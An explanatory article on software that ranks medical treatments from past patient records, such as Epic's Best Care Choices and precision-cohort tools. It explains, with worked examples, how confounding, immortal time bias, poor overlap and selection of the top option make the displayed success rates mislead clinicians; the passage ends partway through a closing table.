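# Recommending treatments from past patient records: how success and cost are estimated, and how the estimates mislead clinicians

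## What a treatment ranking engine does and what its numbers claim

A treatment ranking engine is software that ranks a patient's possible treatments using estimates from earlier patients' records. The estimate is usually a chance of success, such as the share of similar patients whose blood pressure came under control, and some engines add an expected cost. These engines have become practical because hospitals now keep electronic records and pool them, so one database can hold the treatments and outcomes of several hundred million people. Doctors and patients chose those treatments, rather than having them assigned at random, often for reasons that also affected how the patient fared. Many of the errors in the estimates result from this.

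In an example with invented figures, a 58-year-old man has newly diagnosed high blood pressure, and his doctor would be content to start him on any of four drugs: hydrochlorothiazide (a diuretic), losartan, lisinopril or amlodipine. For several thousand past patients of similar age and medical history, a panel in the electronic record shows the share whose blood pressure was under control six months after starting each drug. Hydrochlorothiazide comes first at 69%, then losartan at 64%, lisinopril at 61% and amlodipine at 56%. These percentages describe what happened to other people, whose doctors had reasons for choosing as they did, so this man's chances are not necessarily 13 points better on hydrochlorothiazide than on amlodipine.

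### From one hospital's records to the Green Button

The idea of consulting records this way owes much to a case that Jennifer Frankovich, Christopher Longhurst and Scott Sutherland, physicians at Stanford, described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2011. A 13-year-old girl with lupus, an autoimmune disease, was admitted with heavy protein loss through the kidneys and an inflamed pancreas. Her doctors feared a blood clot. Anticoagulants would make a clot less likely but bleeding more likely. The doctors found no published study that fitted her situation, and the colleagues they asked reached no consensus, so they searched the hospital's records of 98 children with lupus. Ten had developed clots, which were far more common among children with persistent protein loss or an inflamed pancreas. The search took one clinician less than four hours, and the girl began anticoagulants within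 a day of admission. She had no clot and no harm from the drug, but the three physicians conceded that they might never know whether they had decided correctly.

The records search gave only the risk of clotting in children like her. It did not compare children who took anticoagulants with those who did not. The belief that anticoagulants would help came from general medical knowledge.

In 2014 Longhurst, with Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah, proposed in *Health Affairs* to make such searches routine. A "Green Button" in the electronic record would let clinicians whose patients fell outside the guidelines see how similar patients had fared under each option. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019), which Harrington and Shah co-wrote, instead proposed a consultation service staffed by medical and informatics experts. This design puts specialists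 between the clinician's question and the database.

### Best Care Choices for My Patient

Epic Systems, which holds 43.7% of the US acute-care market for electronic health records, now offers a tool close to the original button, called Best Care Choices for My Patient. It draws on Cosmos, a database of de-identified records contributed by health systems that use Epic's software. The records include diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and social circumstances, according to Advocate Health (2026), a hospital group that announced its adoption of Cosmos in February 2026. About 70% of Epic's US health systems had joined Cosmos by August 2025 (Perna, *Epic's AI push goes far beyond ambient scribes*, 2025). Epic's *Cosmos* web page lists 310 million patients and 2,336 hospitals.

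In *'Best Care for My Patient' will give clinicians data-driven treatment insights* (Jercich, 2022), Jackie Gerhart, a physician at Epic, described a query for a 30-year-old woman who has high blood pressure and allergies and takes cholesterol medication. Cosmos then held records for 140 million patients. Her basic criteria might narrow these to 100,000, and adding her raised blood lipids might narrow them to 40,000. The tool would show which treatments those patients' clinicians used when they faced the same question, and the outcomes. For hypertension, the outcome is whether blood pressure fell and by how much, as Johnston Thayer of Epic explained in Healthcare Innovation's *Epic to Pilot Decision Support Tools Using Real-World Data*.

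The rollout has taken longer than Epic expected. In 2022, Gerhart hoped to go live in a year to a year and a half. That October, Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot "within the year", with hypertension as the first condition. In August 2024, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting and bring research insights* reported that two health systems, NYU Langone and Parkview, were testing the tool, which was not yet in live production. WisBusiness' undated *Epic rolling out personalized care data tool this summer* lists providers in Indiana among the first to try it. Parkview is in Indiana, so this may be the same test.

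By August 2026 Best Care Choices was live at nearly 60 organisations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). That is still a small part of Epic's customer base of more than 3,700 hospitals, although one organisation can own many hospitals. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said that a sister tool, Look-Alikes, which finds patients with similar rare conditions, was used 25,000 times in a year. The article gives no usage figure for Best Care Choices.

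People close to the product describe its output quite differently. Gerhart described presenting the data and letting the clinician choose how to use it. Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) lists choosing a medication and deciding whether to operate among the tool's purposes. Faulkner told customers in 2024 that it would show "how effectively each one worked". Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, talked in the WisBusiness article about finding which drug "resulted in the lowest incidence" of stroke or heart attack among "patients just like you", and perhaps picking it. Mark Mabus, Parkview's chief medical informatics officer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *1 health system's path to Epic EHR excellence* that doctors can show patients why a treatment "is being recommended". The same publication's *Epic’s big conference* also describes the tool as giving "treatment recommendations".

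"Worked", "resulted in" and "recommended" all imply something about what a drug does, and a tally of outcomes by drug isn't enough to justify them. The analysis also has to account for why doctors chose each drug. These public descriptions mention filtering on shared characteristics but no further adjustment. Epic is more guarded about its research arm. Gerhart said the findings posted there do not necessarily draw causal conclusions and are meant to prompt more rigorous study.

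Research groups have also piloted "precision cohorts", sets of similar past patients that a model assembles for each case. *Atropos Health And Guidehouse Launch Point-Of-Care Clinical Decision Support Solution*, a press release in Health IT Outcomes, announced another product that brings evidence from records into the clinical workflow. Epic plans to add Curiosity, a generative model trained on Cosmos, to its software in March 2027.

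Saurabh Gombar, lead author on the 2019 proposal and now chief medical officer of Atropos Health, a company in this field, warned about such tools in STAT (2024). He imagined a patient whose blood pressure stays high after six months on low-dose losartan. The software finds 10,000 similar patients and displays the expected fall in blood pressure and the five-year heart attack risk for half a dozen therapies. Hydrochlorothiazide looks best on both, so the doctor adds it. The patient's blood pressure falls, but a year later the patient has gout, a painful joint disease that this class of drug makes more likely.

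The case is invented, and Gombar's company sells a competing service. One patient's gout also would not show that the drug was the wrong choice, since he might have developed it anyway. But Gombar identifies concrete faults. The software defined "similar" without the doctor's input on what mattered, gave no margin of error, and ran on untidy data. It may also have pooled patients at different stages of their illness. If every moment of high blood pressure in a patient's life counts as a match, the most intensive regimen will probably show the best control and the most side effects. A further fault, not on Gombar's list, is that the screen never showed gout, since an engine ranks treatments by the outcomes someone chose to display.

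### "Did well" and "would do better"

*Observational data* are records of ordinary care, in which clinicians and patients chose the treatment, such as the charts of everyone who started amlodipine at a clinic last year. In a *randomised trial*, treatment is assigned by chance, for example by a computer that randomly gives each new patient either amlodipine or hydrochlorothiazide. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how ill a patient is, apart from luck the two groups start out alike and a later difference between them reflects the drugs.

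The man in the consultation has four *potential outcomes*, one for each drug. His blood pressure might fall on lisinopril and stay high on amlodipine, for example. He will start only one of the drugs. If he starts lisinopril, his outcome on amlodipine is a *counterfactual*, which no database will ever contain. An engine estimates it from the outcomes of other people who took amlodipine, which is reasonable to the extent that they resemble him in everything that affects the result.

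Often the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect the outcome, which distorts the comparison between treatments. This is called *confounding by indication*. For example, if doctors give one drug mostly to sicker patients, that drug seems to perform badly. Here is one way the invented percentages for hydrochlorothiazide and amlodipine could have come about, with 1,000 patients on each drug.

| Patients whose pressure came under control | Hydrochlorothiazide | Amlodipine |
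|---|---|---|
| Mild hypertension | 600 of 800 (75%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Severe hypertension | 90 of 200 (45%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Everyone | 690 of 1,000 (69%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

Amlodipine's control rate is five points higher than hydrochlorothiazide's in both mild and severe cases. It trails by 13 points overall because four-fifths of the patients who took it had severe disease. If severity was the only thing that influenced which drug doctors chose, giving all 2,000 patients hydrochlorothiazide would have controlled 60% of them, and giving them all amlodipine would have controlled 65%. The ranking on the screen is backwards. An engine that compares patients of similar severity ranks the drugs correctly, provided that severity is in the record. If doctors based their choices on something they noticed but never wrote down, filtering the records can't correct for it.

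So "patients who got this drug did well" and "this patient would do better on this drug" are different claims, and the first can be true while the second is false. The first supports a *prognostic prediction*, the outcome expected for patients like this one under the care such patients usually received. Choosing a drug calls for a *prediction under intervention*, the outcome expected if a stated treatment were given to patients like this one. Write Y = 1 for success, A for the drug a patient received, X for the recorded characteristics, and Y(a) for the potential outcome under drug a. The panel displays

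P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x),

the success rate among patients of type x who got drug a. The doctor needs

P(Y(a) = 1 | X = x),

the success rate if all patients of type x got it. The two are equal when, among patients of the same type, the choice of drug had nothing to do with how they would have fared. Randomisation secures that by design. With records, somebody has to argue for it. The statistician Frank Harrell draws the same line in Harrell's *EHRs and RCTs* (2017): predictions from good observational data are useful for telling patients what to expect under prevailing practice, while selecting a treatment means answering a "what if" question.

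The usual measures of a predictive model don't help here. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, for example by giving higher scores to patients whose pressure later came under control. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, so that of patients given a 70% chance of control, about 70% achieve it. The backwards panel is perfectly calibrated. It gives 69% for hydrochlorothiazide, and 69% of the patients who took it got their pressure under control.

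A larger database does not remove the bias that arises when doctors choose a treatment for reasons the records omit. Harrell compares two blood pressure drugs in an example where readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, and an unrecorded reason for choosing one drug shifts the estimated difference by 2 mmHg. With m patients on each drug, chance contributes 64/m + 64/m = 128/m to the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. A randomised trial has only that error. An estimate from the records also includes the squared bias, so its error is 128/m + 4, which never falls below 4 however large m becomes. The trial reaches an error of 4 with 32 patients on each drug, so a trial of 64 people is as informative as an unlimited number of records. At 3,000 records the typical error is already about 2.02 mmHg, and another hundred million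 would reduce it by only about 0.02. The 2 mmHg bias is Harrell's assumption. The records would be more informative if the bias were smaller, but its size can't be determined from the records alone.

### The case for using the records

Trials leave many clinical questions unanswered. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Reexamining the Evidence Behind Evidence-Based Medicine, Part 1* quotes critics who see "massive areas of clinical uncertainty" that no randomised trial has addressed, where guidelines rely on expert opinion. It adds that trial results are often too narrow to apply to patients in community practice. According to Gombar in STAT, good evidence supports less than 20% of daily decisions in some specialties. Faulkner has said Epic was told the figure is as low as 10% for prescribed treatments.

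Trials won't close the gap soon because there are too many comparisons to run. Four drugs make six pairs. Including two-drug combinations makes ten regimens and 45 pairs, and the results may differ for patients with asthma or failing kidneys.

Doctors still have to prescribe something when no published research covers a patient like theirs, so they rely on the patients they remember. It is hard to dispute Thayer's point that even a studious physician is unlikely to have read about people with the same age, other illnesses and past treatments as Charlie, a hypothetical new patient. Doctors' memories are also observational data, with the same confounding as the database, far fewer cases, and no reliable count of the patients who never came back. An honestly compiled tally of 40,000 records is better than memory in at least some respects.

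Harrell is not convinced that gaps in trials make patient records a substitute for them. Harrell argues that trials are meant to estimate relative efficacy, which often carries over to patients quite unlike those enrolled. Ibrahim Abbass, who had worked at an organisation where colleagues assessed drugs for insurance coverage, replied in a comment below the essay that many of the trials they relied on had excluded or under-represented older people. Abbass added that the organisation had more than ten years of records on many of its members, who were mostly older, and considered such evidence weaker than a trial but still important. Harrell agreed with much of this, but argued that data too weak to estimate a drug's average effect can hardly show which patients benefit more than others.

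Harrell would use the records to estimate the patient's baseline risk and a trial to compare the treatments. Suppose a trial finds that treatment B multiplies the rate of a serious event by 0.8 relative to treatment A, and that this ratio holds across types of patient. For someone whose records-based risk on A is 10% over three years, the chance of avoiding the event rises from 0.90 to 0.90^0.8, or about 0.92, a gain of two percentage points. For someone whose risk is 40%, it rises from 0.60 to about 0.66, a gain of more than six points. This method keeps confounding out of the comparison between A and B, but it requires a trial of A against B, and no such trial exists for many of the choices on a doctor's screen.

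## Estimating each treatment's chance of success

When no trial has compared the treatments a doctor is considering, a recommendation system has to compare them using patient records. A careful analyst first describes the trial that would have answered the question, then selects the patients and dates that match it, corrects for differences between the people who got each treatment, and finally ranks the treatments. A mistake at any of these steps can reverse the ranking. Ranking also adds its own error, even when the earlier steps are done correctly.

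### Writing down the trial

In the first step, which epidemiologists call *target trial emulation*, the analyst writes the protocol for a randomised trial and then follows it as closely as the records allow. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, says the method has drastically improved observational studies of treatments. Much of the benefit comes from having to make decisions that people can skip in a quick database search. For the four blood pressure drugs, the protocol might look like this.

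| Part of the protocol | The four-drug trial | What a loose search does |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults with newly diagnosed hypertension who have never taken a drug for it | Takes anyone with a high reading, including people on their third drug |
| Options | Start one of the four drugs | Mixes new users with people who have taken the drug for years |
| Start of the clock | Day of the first prescription | Uses diagnosis for some patients and first prescription for others |
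| Outcome | Below 140/90 at six months | Uses whichever reading comes next |
| Length | Six months for everyone | Drops people who never came back |

Including long-term users makes a drug look more successful than it is. Most people who have taken amlodipine for five years tolerate it, and those who stopped in the first month because their ankles swelled are no longer in the group. Other patients never come back, so their follow-up ends before anyone knows the outcome. This is called *censoring*. Leaving these patients out does no harm if they fared like similar patients who stayed, but it inflates a drug's success rate if patients tended to change doctors when the drug failed.

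Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, adapt the idea to software that advises on individual patients. They look for a single decision at a well-defined moment, with a small set of options, an outcome that clinicians consider meaningful, and no clear guideline. The last condition matters because when a guideline settles the choice, nearly all similar patients get the same treatment, and the records contain almost no one treated differently for comparison. They study heart failure patients whose kidneys begin to fail in hospital. Doctors must decide how much diuretic to give these patients, weighing fluid congestion against blood supply to the organs.

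The engine must also use only information the doctor could have had when making the decision. This excludes a blood test from the following week, even if it predicts the outcome very well. If a question fails these conditions, Gutman and colleagues advise narrowing or abandoning it.

### When the clock starts

Suppose 200 people leave hospital after a heart attack, and doctors plan to give 100 of them a drug from the three-month check-up onwards. The drug has no effect. In each group of 100, 20 people die in the first three months and eight more die by the end of the year, so one-year survival is 72% with or without the planned treatment.

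If an analyst instead sorts these people by whether they ever filled a prescription, the treated group contains only the 80 who lived to their check-up, and 72 of them (90%) are alive at one year. The 20 who died before they could start the drug are counted as untreated, so that group now has 120 people and 72 survivors (60%). The drug appears to raise survival by 30 percentage points, even though it has no effect on survival.

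None of the 80 could have died in the first three months, because anyone who died then never became a user of the drug. Epidemiologists call that period *immortal time*. The analyst can correct for it by starting follow-up at the point when patients are eligible and their treatment is chosen. Here, that means starting at the check-up, including only people who are alive and have not yet taken the drug, and counting deaths from then on. Counted this way, eight of 80 people die in each group.

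*Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* distinguishes this error, in which the analyst counts the waiting period as time on treatment, from a less familiar one in which the analyst excludes it. Treated patients then enter the study at their first prescription, having already survived the wait, while untreated patients enter earlier. People who never take a drug have no first prescription, so the analyst has to choose a starting date for them and can easily choose a bad one. Comparing one drug with another avoids this problem because every patient has a first prescription, but the problem remains when a panel includes "no change" among its options.

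The error can be as large in practice as in the invented example. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* describes an experiment by Kuehne and colleagues, who analysed a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. The naive design created an apparent benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that events occurred at 56% of the rate in the comparison group. When they copied the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's own result.

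Similarly, among patients with bladder and other urothelial cancers, those who had immune side effects from immunotherapy seemed to do better than those who didn't. But a patient has to live long enough to develop a side effect. In *Target trial emulation to evaluate the effect of immune-related adverse events*, the association was no longer significant once the analysis avoided this immortal time bias.

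*Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups*, a study of colon cancer, reports that the size of the bias depends on how many patients die early and how many get treated, both of which vary with age. A drug with the same effect at every age could therefore look especially good for 80-year-olds, and software that tailors its advice to each patient would present this artefact as a personalised recommendation.

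### Adjusting for who got which treatment

A well-specified trial protocol doesn't make the groups alike, and Fu notes that confounding still has to be measured and adjusted for. The standard teaching example of confounding is a 1986 kidney stone study, in which Charig and colleagues reported results for 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 who had a keyhole procedure.

| Successful treatment | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
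|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

As in the invented blood pressure example, the treatment that did better within each group did worse overall. Doctors used open surgery for about three-quarters of the large stones, which are harder to treat, and the keyhole procedure for about three-quarters of the small ones.

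*Standardisation* removes the difference in case mix. The analyst takes each treatment's success rate for each type of patient, then averages those rates using the mix of types among all the patients:

P(Y(a) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x)

Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. For open surgery the sum is 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or 83.3%. For the keyhole procedure it is 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8%, or 77.9%, so open surgery now has the higher estimate, reversing the earlier order.

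*Propensity weighting* gets there without any estimate of success by stone size. It uses the *propensity score*, the probability that a patient with given characteristics received a given treatment, written eₐ(x) for treatment a. Each patient who got the treatment counts for 1/eₐ(x) people:

P(Y(a) = 1) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1{Aᵢ = a} × Yᵢ / eₐ(Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of patients, and 1{Aᵢ = a} equals 1 if patient i got treatment a and 0 otherwise. Only 87 of the 357 patients with small stones had open surgery, so each of them counts as 4.103 patients. Each of the 263 open-surgery patients with large stones counts as 1.304. With these weights, the 81 successes among small stones and 192 among large stones add up to about 583 out of 700, which is 83.3% again.

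The two methods agree exactly because a table with two sizes of stone leaves nothing to guess. With dozens of characteristics the analyst has to fit a model, and the model can be wrong. Standardisation needs a good model of the outcome, while weighting needs a good model of how doctors chose. The *doubly robust* estimator uses both, and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct:

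P(Y(a) = 1) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ mₐ(Xᵢ) + 1{Aᵢ = a} × (Yᵢ − mₐ(Xᵢ)) / eₐ(Xᵢ) ]

The term mₐ(x) is the outcome model's predicted chance of success. The rest of the bracket corrects this prediction using the model's errors on patients who got the treatment.

Suppose an outcome model ignores stone size and predicts a 78% chance of success for everyone who has open surgery. Among patients with small stones, it predicts 67.9 successes, 13.1 fewer than the actual 81. Among those with large stones, it predicts 13.1 too many. Weighting these errors by 4.103 and 1.304 gives a net correction of 36.8 successes, or 5.3 points across 700 patients, which raises the estimate from 78% to 83.3%. Now suppose the outcome model is right but the propensity model gives every patient a 50% chance of open surgery. The errors within each stone size cancel, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 83.3%. If both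 models ignore stone size, however, the estimator returns 78%, so it needs at least one of the two models to be right.

The analyst also has to choose which variables go into X. Gutman and colleagues would include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or a good stand-in for it. They would leave out anything the treatment changes. They would also leave out variables that affected only the choice of treatment, because including these can increase both bias and noise. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who recommends quitting smoking to reduce a patient's risk of diabetes. Quitting also changes body mass index, so a model that holds body mass index fixed while switching smoking off will get the answer wrong.

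None of these formulas corrects for unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment, or removes the uncertainty that comes from having only 700 patients. The adjusted advantage of open surgery is 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +12. The advantage is 6.4 points for small stones and 4.3 points for large stones, where the interval is roughly −7 to +16. If an engine printed "open surgery 73%, keyhole 69%" for someone with a large stone, that difference would not be statistically distinguishable from zero.

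### Patients with no counterparts

*Overlap*, also called positivity, is the condition that patients of each kind had a real chance of receiving each treatment compared. The stone data satisfy it, since even the smallest group has 80 people. If surgeons had treated every large stone with open surgery, standardisation would have no success rate to use for the keyhole procedure in large stones, and weighting would divide by zero. A regression model would still give a percentage, but only by relying on an assumption, such as that the gap between the treatments in small stones also holds in large ones. That guess would look like any other estimate on the screen.

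Overlap can also exist but be too small for a reliable estimate. If only one patient in a hundred of some type got the drug, the weighted estimate counts that patient as a hundred people, so a single result noticeably changes the total.

The usual check is to plot the propensity scores of the patients who got each treatment and see whether the plots cover the same range. An AUC of 1, though desirable in most of machine learning, is a problem in a propensity model because such perfect separation suggests that the treated and untreated patients have nothing in common. Gutman and colleagues propose judging the model by its calibration rather than its AUC, and having the software make no recommendation for patients whose scores fall outside set limits.

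They add that doctors hardly need advice for such patients, since the doctors already agree on what to do. That agreement is reassuring when the doctors are right, but if the whole profession habitually chooses a poor treatment, the records contain no such patients who were treated differently, so a ranking engine cannot detect the mistake.

### Models for many characteristics at once

A table of success rates for two stone sizes is short, but thirty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a billion types of patient. Almost every cell in that larger table is empty, so a model has to estimate the missing rates from those of similar patients. A recommendation requires an estimate of the *conditional treatment effect*, the average difference in outcome between two treatments among patients who share the recorded characteristics.

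The simplest machine-learning method, the S-learner, fits one model to all patients, with the treatment as one input among many, then compares each patient's predicted outcome with and without the treatment. A model with hundreds of inputs may barely use the treatment, which shrinks every estimated difference towards zero. The T-learner fits one model to patients who got treatment A and another to those who got treatment B, then subtracts one prediction from the other. The two models make separate errors, and when one group is much smaller than the other, these errors can be mistaken for a difference between the treatments.

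The DR-learner applies the doubly robust formula to one patient at a time. It calculates a stand-in for each patient's unobservable treatment effect, then fits another model to the stand-ins. In the stone data, a patient with a small stone gets +0.35 if open surgery succeeded and −3.76 if it failed. Neither figure is credible as an effect on one person, but the average over all 357 patients with small stones is 0.064, which matches the 6.4 points in the table. The method needs many patients to average out such large swings.

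Other methods, such as the causal forest, use decision trees to find groups with different treatment effects directly. Feuerriegel and colleagues find no clear rules for choosing among the general-purpose learners. They recommend simple regression for small samples and flexible models only for large ones. They also warn that estimates without margins of error can make patients seem to respond very differently to treatment when their outcomes are merely hard to predict.

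Published comparisons of the methods are of limited help because nobody knows the true effect of a treatment for any real patient, so researchers test on data with simulated outcomes. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues) examines the most popular test set, which takes the characteristics of 747 premature infants from a real trial and simulates their results. On it, a neural network called TARNet had an average error of 0.88, and the causal forest had 3.8. But the simulation uses an exponential formula for untreated infants and a linear one for treated infants, which favors methods that model each outcome separately, as TARNet does, over methods that estimate the difference directly. The spread of treatment effects also varied from 0.04 to 51.51 between simulated runs, so a few extreme runs dominated the average error. A vendor's claim that its estimator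 won on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it estimates the effects of blood pressure drugs well.

### Borrowing the comparison from a trial

Harrell's alternative avoids most of this complexity by taking the patient's baseline risk from records and the relative effect of treatment from a trial. The National Academies' *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) reports a similar distinction, made by David Kent of Tufts Medical Center, between models that separate patients by their risk of the outcome and models that separate them by the likely effect of treatment. Separating patients by risk is much easier because the records contain the outcomes.

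The method tolerates some confounding. Suppose doctors tended to give drug A to healthier people. A baseline risk estimated from people on A will be too low for a typical patient, and the calculated benefit of switching to B will be too small. But the error can't turn a benefit into a harm, since the trial determines whether B is better or worse than A. The analyst must take the baseline from patients on a known treatment, because if half the people in the records were already on B, the engine would apply B's benefit to a risk that B had already partly reduced.

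A patient's predicted benefit can depend heavily on whether the risk ratio or the odds ratio is assumed to stay constant from patient to patient. Suppose a trial found an event rate of 20% on treatment A and 16% on treatment B, which gives a risk ratio of 0.8 and an odds ratio of 0.76. For a patient whose risk on A is 60%, the risk ratio predicts a risk of 48% on B, while the odds ratio predicts 53%. The predicted reduction is therefore either 12 or 7 percentage points, and a single trial rarely has enough high-risk patients to show which ratio stays constant.

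If the ratio is constant across patients, the drug that works better for one patient works better for all of them. Patients differ only in how much they gain from the better drug, which matters when that drug is expensive or has side effects. This method therefore can't identify which patients would do better on amlodipine and which on lisinopril.

### The precision-cohort studies

Precision cohorts return to counting outcomes among similar patients. *Personalized treatment options for chronic diseases using precision cohort analytics* (Ng, Kartoun and colleagues, 2021) describes probably the fullest published version, built from the records of about 2.5 million patients of a health care provider in eastern Massachusetts. It covered high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and high cholesterol. In a pilot, primary care physicians used the blood pressure and diabetes models during clinic visits.

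The unit of analysis is a *decision point*, a visit at which the patient's condition was out of control and the doctor could have changed the treatment. For hypertension, it is the visit with the second of two consecutive high readings no more than a year apart. There were 733,300 such visits by 157,942 people. For each visit, the researchers recorded the patient's state beforehand, what the doctor did, and whether a later reading was under control.

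When a new patient arrives, the software first keeps only the decision points that match the patient on filter variables, such as age band and current drugs. It then ranks those by a similarity score, which is a weighted distance across the patients' other characteristics. A learning algorithm sets the weights so that characteristics associated with blood pressure control count for more. In the paper's example, filtering reduced about 733,000 decision points to 130,000, and the similarity score reduced those to 15,000. The software groups these by what the doctor did and shows the percentage with controlled blood pressure in each group.

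The cut-off for similarity is a compromise, because admitting more decision points makes the groups larger but less alike. The researchers measured how alike they were by comparing each characteristic's average at visits where the doctor changed treatment with its average at visits where the doctor did not, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation. In the example, the result was below 0.03, so the groups were very similar.

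That check compares patients whose treatment changed with patients whose treatment didn't. It doesn't compare patients given different new drugs, though a clinician reading the screen would naturally compare the drugs. Suppose the patients whose treatment didn't change average 65 years old, those given one new drug average 55, and an equal number given another average 75. The combined "change" group also averages 65, so the two groups are perfectly balanced on average age, even though the two drugs' percentages come from patients whose average ages differ by 20 years. Filtering and similarity ranking make so wide a gap unlikely, but the balance figure would not reveal it.

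The hypertension analysis also measured outcomes differently depending on whether treatment changed, which a trial would not permit. For patients whose treatment stayed the same, the outcome was the first reading after the decision point, but for patients whose treatment changed, readings in the first 14 days didn't count. If a patient's first reading came on day five and was high, it counted as a failure if the treatment was unchanged but was ignored if the treatment was new. The researchers were presumably allowing time for new drugs to work. Their diabetes and cholesterol analyses used the same window for all patients.

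Ng and colleagues found at least one option with significantly better outcomes than no change at 75% of decision points for hypertension, 74% for diabetes and 85% for cholesterol. In a companion paper, Tang and colleagues (2021) estimated that always choosing the best option in the patient's precision cohort would have controlled hypertension in 65.1% of patients, compared with the 48.0% who actually had it under control.

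Pinho, Meijer and de Graaf, in *Deriving Treatment Decision Support From Dutch Electronic Health Records*, tried the method on 11,490 people with type 2 diabetes in Dutch general practice. The software ran, but most groups were too small for differences between treatments to reach statistical significance. When the outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, only ten sets of patients defined by the filter variables had more than 200 decision points.

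In their totals for all patients, before any matching on similarity, whether metformin did better than no change depended on the outcome measured. Starting metformin in an untreated patient led to control in 57.6% of cases judged by HbA1c, against 44.2% for no change, but in only 17.2% judged by fasting glucose, against 23.3%. Starting with lifestyle advice alone did better than metformin on both measures, with 64.3% controlled on HbA1c and 31.8% on glucose, so a program that sorted these totals would rank metformin, the usual first drug for diabetes, below lifestyle advice. Doctors probably give advice alone to milder cases, so its advantage looks like confounding by indication. Dose increases also counted as "no change", because the data didn't include doses, and that would raise the success rate for "no change".

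### What choosing the best option does to its percentage

Suppose ten treatments each succeed in 50% of patients, and the records hold 30 patients on each, with no confounding. By chance, some will have a recorded success rate of 43% and others 57%. The treatment at the top of the list will have a recorded rate of about 64% on average, and at least 60% in 86% of such lists. A doctor who takes that rate as the next patient's chance of success will overestimate it, because the true chance is still 50%.

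The inflation comes from using the same patients both to pick the winner and to estimate its success rate. With 30 patients per treatment, the standard error of each percentage is 9.1 points, and the largest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth. Larger groups reduce the inflation, so the winner averages 54.4% with 300 patients per treatment and 51.4% with 3,000. Narrowing the search to people more like the patient makes the groups smaller, which increases the inflation.

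Ng and colleagues corrected for multiple testing with the Bonferroni method, which for ten options would require a p-value below 0.005 for each comparison instead of 0.05. This makes it unlikely that a useless option will be marked as significantly better. But it doesn't shrink the percentages shown for the options that pass, and it can make the exaggeration worse. For example, suppose an option truly succeeds in 55% of patients, against 50% under no change, and that 200 patients received it and the comparison group is very large. The screen will mark this option as significant only if its measured advantage is at least about ten points, which is twice the real benefit.

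The test also assumes that observations are independent, but the hypertension data average 4.6 decision points per person, and someone whose blood pressure stays high for years contributes repeatedly. Treating these decision points as if they came from different people makes the results look more certain than they are.

Leave-one-out validation also does little to prevent overestimating the top option's success rate. The researchers removed each decision point in turn before building the cohort for it, which stops a patient's outcome at that visit from influencing the advice for the same visit. But the patient's other visits stay in, and removing one visit out of 15,000 hardly changes which option ranks first or the percentage shown for it. The outcomes of the same thousands of patients are still used both to choose the top option and to estimate its success rate.

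A rough calculation suggests that selection accounts for a minority of the 17-point gain in hypertension, a common disease with a large database. Doctors did not change the drug at 81% of the decision points. If the same holds in a cohort of 15,000, about 2,850 visits involve a change, or 285 for each of ten options if divided equally. If all ten options were equally effective, luck alone would raise the highest observed success rate by about 4.6 points. Real groups are uneven, and results from small groups vary more, although they are also less likely to pass the significance test. In a dataset the size of the Dutch one, selection could account for most of an apparent gain.

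The 48.0% reflects what doctors actually did, which was usually to leave the drugs unchanged even though the patient's blood pressure was too high. Adding any sensible drug at those visits would probably have helped some of these patients. The 17 points may therefore mostly measure the benefit of doing something, together with the more lenient reading window for patients whose treatment changed. They don't measure how much better the top-ranked drug is than the next one, which is the comparison a ranking engine is meant to provide.

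One remedy for the inflation is to pull extreme estimates back towards the average, moving noisier ones further. If the treatments' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and each estimate has a standard error of 9.1 points, the best guess keeps 25/(25 + 83), or 23%, of the estimate's distance from the average. A displayed 64% becomes 53%.

The other remedy is to choose the treatment using one set of patients and estimate its success rate in another. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Personalized Medicine with Software* (2014) describes a program that does this for trials with two treatments and reports a cross-validated estimate of how much a personalised rule improves on a baseline strategy. For the precision cohorts, one could split the database by person, pick the best option in one half and measure its success rate in the other. One could also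 use this split to compare the engine with a simple rule, such as adding the most common suitable drug for everyone whose blood pressure is high. That would give a fairer estimate of how much the ranking adds, though it wouldn't remove confounding.

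## What counterfactual reasoning adds and where it stops

A percentage on a ranking engine's screen could be the answer to any of three questions, shown below for the 58-year-old man with high blood pressure.

| Kind of question | Example | What would check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prognosis | How often does blood pressure come under control in men like him, treated as such men usually are? | Following such men under usual care |
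| Intervention | How often would it come under control if all such men started amlodipine? | A trial that assigns amlodipine at random |
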